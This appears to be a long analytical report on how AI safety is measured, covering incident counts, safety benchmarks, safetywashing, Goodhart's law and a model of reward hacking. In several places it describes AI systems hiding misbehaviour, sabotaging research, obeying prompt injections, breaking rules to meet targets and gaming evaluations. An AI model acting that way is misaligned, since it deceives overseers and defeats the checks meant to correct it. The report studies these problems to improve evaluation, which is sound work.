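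SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. Yet the AI Safety Index gives OpenAI, Google and Meta 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way reporting. The companies may have no such channel, may have one that falls short of the Index's standard, or may have one that isn't described in the documents the institute read. An auditor with access to the companies could find out which.

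Audits could therefore reveal much more about practice than a public scorecard can. However, an auditor can hardly check whether a company has kept a vague promise, and the AI Safety Index found that safety frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds. If auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, the company also has a reason to promise less. Minimum standards would reduce that problem if they were specific enough, but those under the White House accord are voluntary.

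A legal duty does not guarantee disclosure either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The paper also reviewed five summaries from other developers, including small open-source teams, and four met its standard, so developers can produce an adequate summary.

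### Does a low incident count mean safety?

A company can report only the incidents it knows about, so if it reports none, its systems may be safe or its staff may not be looking. The experts who graded whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral disagreed over the same problem. Some gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation, while others thought there was not much to evaluate.

High counts are just as hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives a record 362 reported AI incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) points out that more cases come to public notice as more people use AI. If the number of users grew by more than 55%, incidents per user fell. The count also depends heavily on who is counting. A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich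 countries, has recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month, close to the AI Index's figure for all of 2025.

AI systems that hide their misbehaviour make the problem worse, and Chan and colleagues warn that the recorded number of subversion incidents could be far below the true number as a result. Companies may also disagree about what to count, because an AI system that seems to sabotage an experiment may only have misunderstood its instructions.

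Another of the 14 metrics could help. It measures how often a company's monitoring catches an AI system that staff have told to sabotage research in a controlled test. If monitoring catches 20% of these planted attempts and the company finds 5 real incidents in a year, the true number may be about 25. If better monitoring catches 80% of planted attempts the next year and finds 12 real incidents, the true number may be about 15. The company then has to report more than twice as many incidents, even though the estimated total has fallen by 40%.

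This correction is rough, because real attempts may be harder to catch than planted ones, but it is still much more informative than the count alone. Knowing who discovered each incident and how long that took would also help. If customers or journalists find most of a company's incidents, its own monitoring is probably poor, even if it reports few. A regulator who ranked companies by the raw count would reward those that look least carefully for incidents.

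## Do existing safety benchmarks agree, and do they measure safety?

Incident counts depend on how hard people look for incidents. Safety benchmarks avoid this problem because every model gets the same prompts or tasks and is scored by the same rule. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers have built hundreds of benchmarks. If the benchmarks measure safety, those that test the same kind of safety should rank models in roughly the same order. The ranking should also differ from a ranking by general ability.

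### What 210 safety benchmarks test

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks on topics such as safety, bias, privacy and red teaming, found in conference papers and preprints. The reviewers worked in batches, noting which risks each benchmark tests, how it scores them and how it relates the score to the real world. After 160 benchmarks, new batches stopped revealing new patterns, and the reviewers continued to 210 to confirm this.

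Of the 210, 170 (81%) test only risks that researchers already know and understand, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, such as jailbreaks that a program invents during the test. Five test for problems that are well understood elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers tend to overlook, and only two look for dangers that nobody had predicted. Testing known risks is sensible, since a tester has to know what counts as a failure, but it becomes a problem when people read the score as a measure of safety in general.

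Most of the scores are also crude. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so an insult can count as much as instructions for a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks grade how severe a failure is, and 14 of those cite research, industry standards or usage policies to justify their grades. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's, or give no reason. 143 benchmarks (68%) test single exchanges, so they miss dangerous requests that a user spreads over several messages.

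These percentages are approximate. The reviewers read until no new patterns appeared, which is a good way to find the kinds of flaw that exist but does not produce a random sample, and they describe their counts as indicative. Even if the sample is moderately biased, a limitation found in four out of five benchmarks would still be common.

Benchmarks of general ability have similar weaknesses. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They found problems in how benchmark papers define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Their first recommendations are to define the property being tested and to measure only that property. Isolating the property is especially hard for safety, because almost any test also requires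 the model to read, reason and follow instructions.

### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

A model that refuses 95% of hateful requests and 95% of sexual ones has the same score on both, but users may make one kind of request far more often. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* therefore proposes a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

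The result estimates the share of all requests that are such requests and that the model does not refuse. The paper's example is Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark of 5,694 prompts based on the risks named in laws and company policies. The shares of real requests come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models.

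| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Result in the paper's main table | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0115 |

The paper's main table swaps the results for violence and sexual content. It seems to swap their refusal rates too, because a fuller table in the appendix gives the rates shown here, and only those rates produce the printed results. If the main table's refusal rates were right, the results would be about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content. With either set of rates, the model lets through sexual requests much more often than violent ones, by a factor of about ten using the appendix's rates and six using the main table's.

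Even that conclusion depends on whose requests we count. *WildChat* also gives figures for ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.08% of that collection as sexual and 0.06% as violent. With those percentages, the results are 0.00016 and 0.00009, and the tenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Neither collection is a fair sample of all users, so a developer would need data from its own service.

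The formula also assumes that every answer short of a refusal is a failure. *AIR-Bench 2024* gives 0 for a harmful answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive one and 1 for a refusal, but its refusal rate counts only the 1s, so some of the unrefused requests got answers that were no use to anyone. The formula further assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts. Those prompts state a risky intention clearly, and some add a fake endorsement from an authority to get past safeguards. A message that the moderation tool flags as sexual may be nothing like them.

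Newer models make the calculation harder. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 1.00 for both violence and adult content, so the formula gives zero however common the requests are. But a model that refuses all of 100 test prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. Since 5.93% of WildChat messages are sexual requests, that rate would leave about 18 unrefused sexual requests in every 10,000 messages. Perfect scores should therefore be reported with an upper limit on the failure rate.

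Frequency also differs from harm, since one successful request for help with a weapon could matter more than thousands of explicit stories. The paper partly accounts for severity in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the paper assumes that 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. The burden is the more useful number for deciding which model's safeguards to improve first, but it is misleading for a parent choosing between the two models.

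### One name, different measurements

Two benchmarks can report a metric with the same name and measure different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) calls this "metric collision". It catalogues 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and records what each one's metrics count, who or what judges the answers, how the benchmark combines the results, and what kind of attacker it assumes.

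Benchmarks use the term "safety score" for different measurements. In NESSiE, a model's safe score depends on whether it withholds forbidden information, which a program checks by searching for keywords. In MedSafetyBench, the medical safety score is a weighted measure of how well the model meets standards of medical safety. A model could score 90% on one and 40% on the other without any contradiction. Someone who saw only the two numbers might conclude that one of the tests was wrong, or average them into a meaningless figure.

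Benchmarks also measure attack success rate differently. Some count every successful attack, some count each attack strategy only once, and others grade how harmful the answer is. Suppose 10 attacks out of 100 succeed, 8 of them with the same strategy and the other 2 with a different strategy each. Counting attacks gives ten successes, and counting strategies gives three. The count of attacks is better for estimating how often attackers will succeed, and the count of strategies is better for estimating how many weaknesses the developer has to fix.

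Solanke also finds nearly identical measurements under different names. NESSiE reports safety, helpfulness and a combined score, all from the same pairs of test cases. The combined score is still useful because it credits a model only for withholding the forbidden information in one case and providing the permitted information in the other, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score but a combined score of zero.

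Solanke shows that metric collision happens but has not counted how often, and acknowledges that a full count would strengthen the case. Solanke proposes that every benchmark publish the exact definition of each metric, including the judge and any departure from standard usage. Readers could then see which scores they can compare. Making the other scores comparable would require rerunning the tests under one definition.

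### Contradictory rankings of AI agents

AI agents are models that use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on three agent benchmarks and took published scores for a fourth. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to meet a performance target and records whether it breaks rules to do so. These are the failure rates for five of the models:

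| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement among the benchmarks with Kendall's W, which is 1 if they all rank the models identically and close to 0 if every model has about the same average rank. They got 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that about 94% of sets of random rankings would agree at least that well.

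However, the AgentDojo column is somewhat suspect. Both it and the InjecAgent column report attack success rates for prompt injection, yet three leading models apparently obeyed the hidden instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think these models are so capable that they follow every instruction, including the attacker's, but that does not explain why they ignored the attacker on InjecAgent. The column may instead be inverted. Li and colleagues calculated it as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" result, so if that result already recorded successful attacks, the subtraction would make the safest models look the least safe.

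Reversing the published column would raise W from about 0.19 to 0.56 for the 11 models with all four scores, when tied models are given the same rank. The first value is no better than chance, and the second indicates moderate agreement. Li and colleagues note that most of AgentDojo's separate test environments rank the models similarly, but they would do so even if the scores were reversed. Only the original logs can show whether they were. InjecAgent adds little to either value of W, because 10 of the 11 models scored exactly 0% and the other failed one case in 50.

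*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of disagreement. It compared 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of other agents' actions from unsafe ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge, labelling 96% of them unsafe. GPT-4.1-nano, which best resisted prompt injection on InjecAgent, came 13th on AgentHarm.

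Wang and colleagues argue that such disagreement does not make any of the benchmarks invalid, because refusing a harmful task, ignoring a hidden instruction and judging someone else's actions are different skills. It does mean that no one of these scores can be used as a model's "agent safety". Tests of more similar behaviour agreed better. AgentHarm scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on prompts from StrongREJECT, after an adjustment for general knowledge. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.) The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

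The same study shows that correlations based on only a few models can easily be misleading. Across the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks. Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

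A scoring rule can reward a model for always giving the same answer. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction *p* of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so that model would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models that completed the test scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records fixes this, because a model that always gives the same answer then scores 0.5.

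AgentHarm scores how much of each harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. This may partly explain why a small model like Llama-3.1-8B came first. If so, its safety would disappear as soon as it became more competent.

### Safetywashing

On other safety benchmarks, models score higher as they become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) studied these benchmarks and warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

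First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. This gives a table, or matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then reduced each row to one number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most (the first principal component). If *B* is the rescaled matrix and *v* is the list of weights, model *i* gets the capability score (*Bv*)ᵢ. Models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on the others, so this number captured about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

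Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | whether people can supervise AI on difficult texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | understanding of everyday morality | 0.82 |
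| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | absence of social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | resistance to jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate more strongly with general ability than many tests of general ability do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability.

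The name of the property a benchmark measured was a poor guide to which half the benchmark would be in. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. But on right-or-wrong predictions, the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model scores better because it is more accurate, even though both are equally well calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a metric that isolates calibration error had a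 correlation of 0.20.

The individual correlations are imprecise. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 0.4 as low, but a correlation of 0.4 measured on 26 models has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the models come from the same family. A correlation like 0.89 is well above the threshold, but benchmarks near 0.4 could fall on either side of it with a different set of models.

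### What a correlation with capability means

Some safety properties improve as models become more capable. A model that knows more medicine is less likely to repeat a dangerous myth about vaccines, which makes its users safer. Because TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with capabilities, a higher score is weak evidence that a safety intervention worked. The correlation doesn't show that truthfulness is unimportant or that the improvement is an illusion.

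Suppose a company releases a larger model with new honesty training, and its TruthfulQA score rises from 60% to 70%. If other models of that size and capability score about 69%, the training may have added one point or nothing. To find out, the company could compare versions of the same model with and without the honesty training, as in the PolicyAlign table. The versions would differ much less in capability, so even a benchmark that correlates strongly with capability could be useful. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work this way within a single model, but they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. They say that image recognition researchers earlier moved from metrics that controlled for capability to ones that did not.

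A correlation across models also does not establish its cause. Larger models often come from companies that can afford more safety training, so that training could have produced the safer answers and therefore the correlation. Ren and colleagues partly checked this by repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. TruthfulQA's correlation was still about 0.70, which suggests that capability explains much of it.

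They also suggest that researchers should work only on the problems that more capable models are unlikely to solve. This is reasonable advice for a researcher choosing a topic, but it assumes that the improvement will continue, arrive before the harm and be large enough. A rank correlation cannot show any of that. For example, the correlation would be perfect if safety scores rose with every increase in capability, even if they rose only from 40% to 45% overall.

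A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues say explicitly. Scores from coin tosses would have a correlation of about zero. WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, has a strongly negative correlation because a model scores well in this analysis by lacking that knowledge. A developer can't improve the score by making the model more capable, so Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark fairly safe from safetywashing. But the least capable model will probably get the best score without any safety work, so here too the useful comparison is between versions of the same model.

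More capable models can be both more truthful and more useful to a terrorist, so neither a truthfulness score nor a misuse score alone shows whether the overall risk has gone up or down.

### Later tests of the same idea

A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports the main warning. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped the benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and analysed the remaining 48. It grouped these by the property each claims to measure, then checked whether benchmarks agreed within each group (convergent validity) and agreed less between groups (discriminant validity).

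Many safety benchmarks failed the first of these checks. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had near-zero or negative correlations with others of the same kind. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with ability tests than with others of their own kind, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with ability was negative, meaning more capable models did worse. Ability tests of "reasoning" and "knowledge", by contrast, ranked models so similarly that they may not be measuring separate things.

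The tests for one pair of safety properties worked as their designers intended. Models that scored well for refusing harmful requests tended to score badly for over-refusal, which is good evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things.

A shared format often predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues estimated both relationships across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they divided the benchmarks into three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When they distinguished only between tests with a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and subject no longer predicted agreement. Two refusal benchmarks may therefore agree because they use the same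 kind of judge.

Safety benchmarks may also agree weakly because a category such as "bias" covers several separate problems. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and is useful because those signs need not rise and fall together. If "bias" is similar, the benchmarks could all be sound, but a developer who reports only one of them has left most of the subject untested. The researchers also grouped the benchmarks themselves, because many benchmark papers describe only vaguely what they measure.

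*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents choose dangerous tools when they have the opportunity, and finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. This doesn't necessarily contradict the safetywashing analysis, since Ren and colleagues also found low correlations for some benchmarks, and results can differ between tests. The difference in how the two studies measure capability is more awkward. *PropensityBench* uses ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues classed the same website, then called Chatbot Arena, as an *alignment* benchmark, and criticised it for having a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Both studies in effect treat the votes as a sign of capability, but a company could still cite the same rating as evidence of either alignment or capability.

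Wang and colleagues found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on which of its metrics is used. On R-Judge, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The latter correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, so reported correlations with capability should include the date and the models tested.

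Despite these findings, the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model is often its score on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reads carelessly. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on the half of BBQ where the text does contain the answer had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting that half as a safety result, even though BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

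## Why does rewarding a measured outcome draw effort away from the rest?

A poor benchmark does the most damage when a funder uses its scores to choose grants or a developer trains a model to raise them. People have limited time and AI systems have limited computation, so if only some of what matters is rewarded, they gain by doing more of that and less of the rest. Optimizing for a proxy can also make it fail in other ways.

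### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens whenever someone picks the highest scorer. Suppose a funder tests 20 short courses in AI safety on small groups and expands the one whose students improved most. A high score usually reflects both merit and luck, so the winning course is probably less effective than its result suggests, even if nobody running the courses tried to impress the funder.

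In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. For example, fewer harmful answers usually mean a safer model, but a model that produces only gibberish also gives no harmful answers. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for this. The evaluator may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of data, or the relationship between proxy and goal may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

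Causal failure happens when an intervention changes the proxy without affecting the goal. Suppose companies with detailed safety frameworks have fewer accidents, but only because large safety teams both write better frameworks and prevent accidents. A law that required detailed frameworks would then improve the documents without adding anyone to a safety team. A law that required large teams might well prevent accidents, but once every company had one, the remaining differences between frameworks would be little use for predicting which companies have accidents.

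Adversarial failure occurs when someone exploits a metric for aims that differ from those of the people who set it. If a company pays its engineers for each safety flaw they report, some may leave flaws in their own code to report later. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because the British paid for dead ones. People can also exploit a metric without being offered a reward for it. For example, a training programme that knows funders look at placement rates can admit people who would have found jobs anyway.

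These failures often occur together, but they need different remedies. More data reduces the effect of luck on a ranking, but it takes a randomised test to show whether a detailed framework prevents accidents or merely accompanies a large safety team. No amount of old data can show how people will behave once their pay depends on the metric.

### How overrated is the winner?

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Its size is easy to calculate if the true effects and the errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The best estimate of an intervention's true effect, compared with the average intervention, is:

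measured effect × *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the variance of the true effects and *b* is the variance of the errors, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, then *a* is 1, *b* is 4, and the multiplier is one-fifth. An intervention that measures 10 points above average probably has a true effect only about 2 points above average.

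A measured lead of 10 would be extremely rare with these spreads. If a funder ranks 20 programmes, the one ranked first will on average score 4.2 points above the mean, but its true value will average only 0.8 above the mean. The programme that is truly best, which is probably a different one, will on average be 1.9 above the mean. The ranking is still useful, since a programme chosen at random would on average be no better than the mean, but it would be a mistake to plan on a true lead of 4.2. Halving the measurement errors would raise the average true lead of the top-ranked programme from 0.8 to 1.3.

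When some programmes have noisier results than others, the top scorer may not be the best choice. Suppose programme A scores 4 with an error spread of 2, and programme B scores 2 with an error spread of 1. After adjusting for this error, the estimated true effects are 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B, so the funder should choose B. A ranking that ignores differences in error will favour badly measured programmes, because they get more of the extreme scores.

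The formula also assumes that the errors have nothing to do with the true effects. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption, and the multiplier becomes:

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

The covariance *c* is negative if worse interventions tend to have errors that inflate their scores more, for example because weak programmes exaggerate more. With the same spreads as before and a *c* of −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a programme that scores 4 points above average is probably 1 point below it. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for cases where the true effects vary more than the errors. In those cases, interventions with higher scores always have larger true effects on average. Funders of AI safety work can't assume that the true effects vary more than the errors.

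### When does choosing more strictly stop helping?

A funder might raise the bar from the top 10% of applicants to the top 1% to get better projects. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether this works depends on the tail of the measure's error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The paper writes the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error, and calculates what happens to *G* as the bar for *M* rises.

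A simplified example shows why the tail of the error distribution matters. Suppose half of all projects are good, with a true value of 1, and half are useless, with a true value of 0. If a project must score at least 5 to pass, a good one needs an error of at least 4 and a useless one an error of at least 5. The table gives the share of passing projects that are good for three kinds of error.

| Bar | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (chance of exceeding *x* is e⁻ˣ) | Power-law error (chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³, for *x* of 1 or more) |
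|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

A normal error of at least 5 is about 110 times rarer than one of at least 4, so few useless projects pass, and raising the bar excludes even more of them. With exponential errors, a useless project is 2.7 times less likely to pass than a good one however high the bar is, so raising it doesn't help the funder. Power-law errors have a thick tail, so huge errors are not much rarer than large ones. At a bar of 10, a good project is only 1.4 times as likely to pass as a useless one, and at a very high bar the funder does little better than choosing at random.

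El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same three patterns when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential or power-law, and when the goal and the errors are both normal. They also show that if both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes almost perfectly correlated with the goal among the top scorers. Strict selection could therefore work well if a few research projects are enormously valuable and evaluators rarely make enormous mistakes.

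El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to warn against selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between measure and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would mean accepting at least the top 48%, and a correlation of 0.99 at least the top 14%. This is far too strict as a general rule. With independent normal errors, selecting a smaller fraction always helps on average. In one of their examples, where the goal and the error both have thick tails but the error's is thicker, selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in 4 million.

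In all these cases, overly strict selection at worst leaves the funder with an average project. The result can be much worse if the least desirable options have the most extreme errors. A safety test would have this problem if the most dangerous models were also the best at faking good answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected value of the goal can then fall without limit.

A thinner tail is not always safer in such cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example where large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero. Doubling the bar then divides the expected goal by 4 if the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*², but by 16 if the tail is thinner and the chance falls as 1/*x*⁴.

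Optimizing a measure can give poor results even when it correlates strongly with the goal, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang show with a simulated recommendation algorithm. Its designers measure users' satisfaction but underestimate how much past recommendations change what users want. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction (61,099) had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

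Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that developers can't write down everything they want from such a system, so nobody can calculate the error's tail or work out in advance where further training would begin to do harm. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise, but someone who doesn't know where the harm begins can't tell which limit is safe. Maier and colleagues also consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default, because the error can grow in every respect that the proxy leaves out. The worry is reasonable, but the theorems don't establish it, since they start from an assumed tail. An evaluator can learn something about the tail by checking a few options at each score level with a slower, better method to see whether higher scores still go with better results.

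### Paying for one task at the expense of another

The calculations so far leave out how people react to being ranked, which economists have long studied. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, because the tests covered only basic skills.

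An AI company's safety team could have the same problem. Suppose its staff fix known flaws and also look for dangers that nobody has thought of, but the company can count only the fixes. If it pays a bonus for each fix, employees give up bonus money whenever they spend time looking for new dangers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage with no bonus. They assume that workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it between tasks. On a fixed wage, workers are therefore willing to divide their work as the employer asks. Any bonus for the measured task makes them put all their time into that task.

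If the unmeasured task is less vital, some bonus may be worth paying. Ignoring the cost of making people's pay risky, the best reward for each unit of measured work in a two-task version of the model is:

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the company. *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as someone does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how quickly it becomes more burdensome as they do more of the measured task. If *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ are all 1 and *C*₁₂ is 0.5, the company should pay a bonus of 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. But if fixing known flaws makes it easier to spot new dangers, *C*₁₂ is negative. At −0.5, the company should pay 1.5, because the bonus encourages both tasks.

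Another remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group easy-to-measure tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. The company could pay some employees a bonus for fixing flaws and others a fixed salary to look for new dangers.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that paying workers for something other than the employer's real objective generally doesn't produce the best possible incentives, even if the workers don't mind risk. How far the incentives fall short depends on how the measure is related to the objective. A bonus for each flaw fixed could work well if the easiest flaws to fix are also the most dangerous. But if most of the easy ones are trivial, and only the staff know which, they can earn the bonus by fixing those.

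### The same theory for an AI system

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put an AI system in the worker's place, with its evaluation in place of pay. The quality of its work has *N* dimensions, such as accuracy, brevity and candour, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. Each dimension has a true value *w*, and each measured dimension also has a reward weight *r*. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the true goal. The system then acts as if the dimensions had these effective weights:

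- measured dimensions: *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*
- unmeasured dimensions: (1 − *λ*)*w*

The system divides a limited amount of effort among the dimensions. Effort *e* spent on a dimension produces quality *g*(*e*), with diminishing returns. At the system's best division, the effective weight multiplied by *g*′(*e*), the extra quality from a little more effort, is the same for every dimension (the first-order condition). If it were higher for one dimension than for another, the system could do better by moving effort from the second to the first.

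Suppose there are two dimensions, accuracy and candour about uncertainty, each with a true value of 1. The evaluation measures only accuracy, with a reward weight of 1. The effort budget is 1, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The optimal effort on each dimension is then proportional to the square of its effective weight. At *λ* = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for candour, so effort splits in the ratio 1 to 0.25, with 0.8 going to accuracy and 0.2 to candour.

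| *λ* | Effort on accuracy | Effort on candour | Measured score | True value of both | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.09 | 23% |

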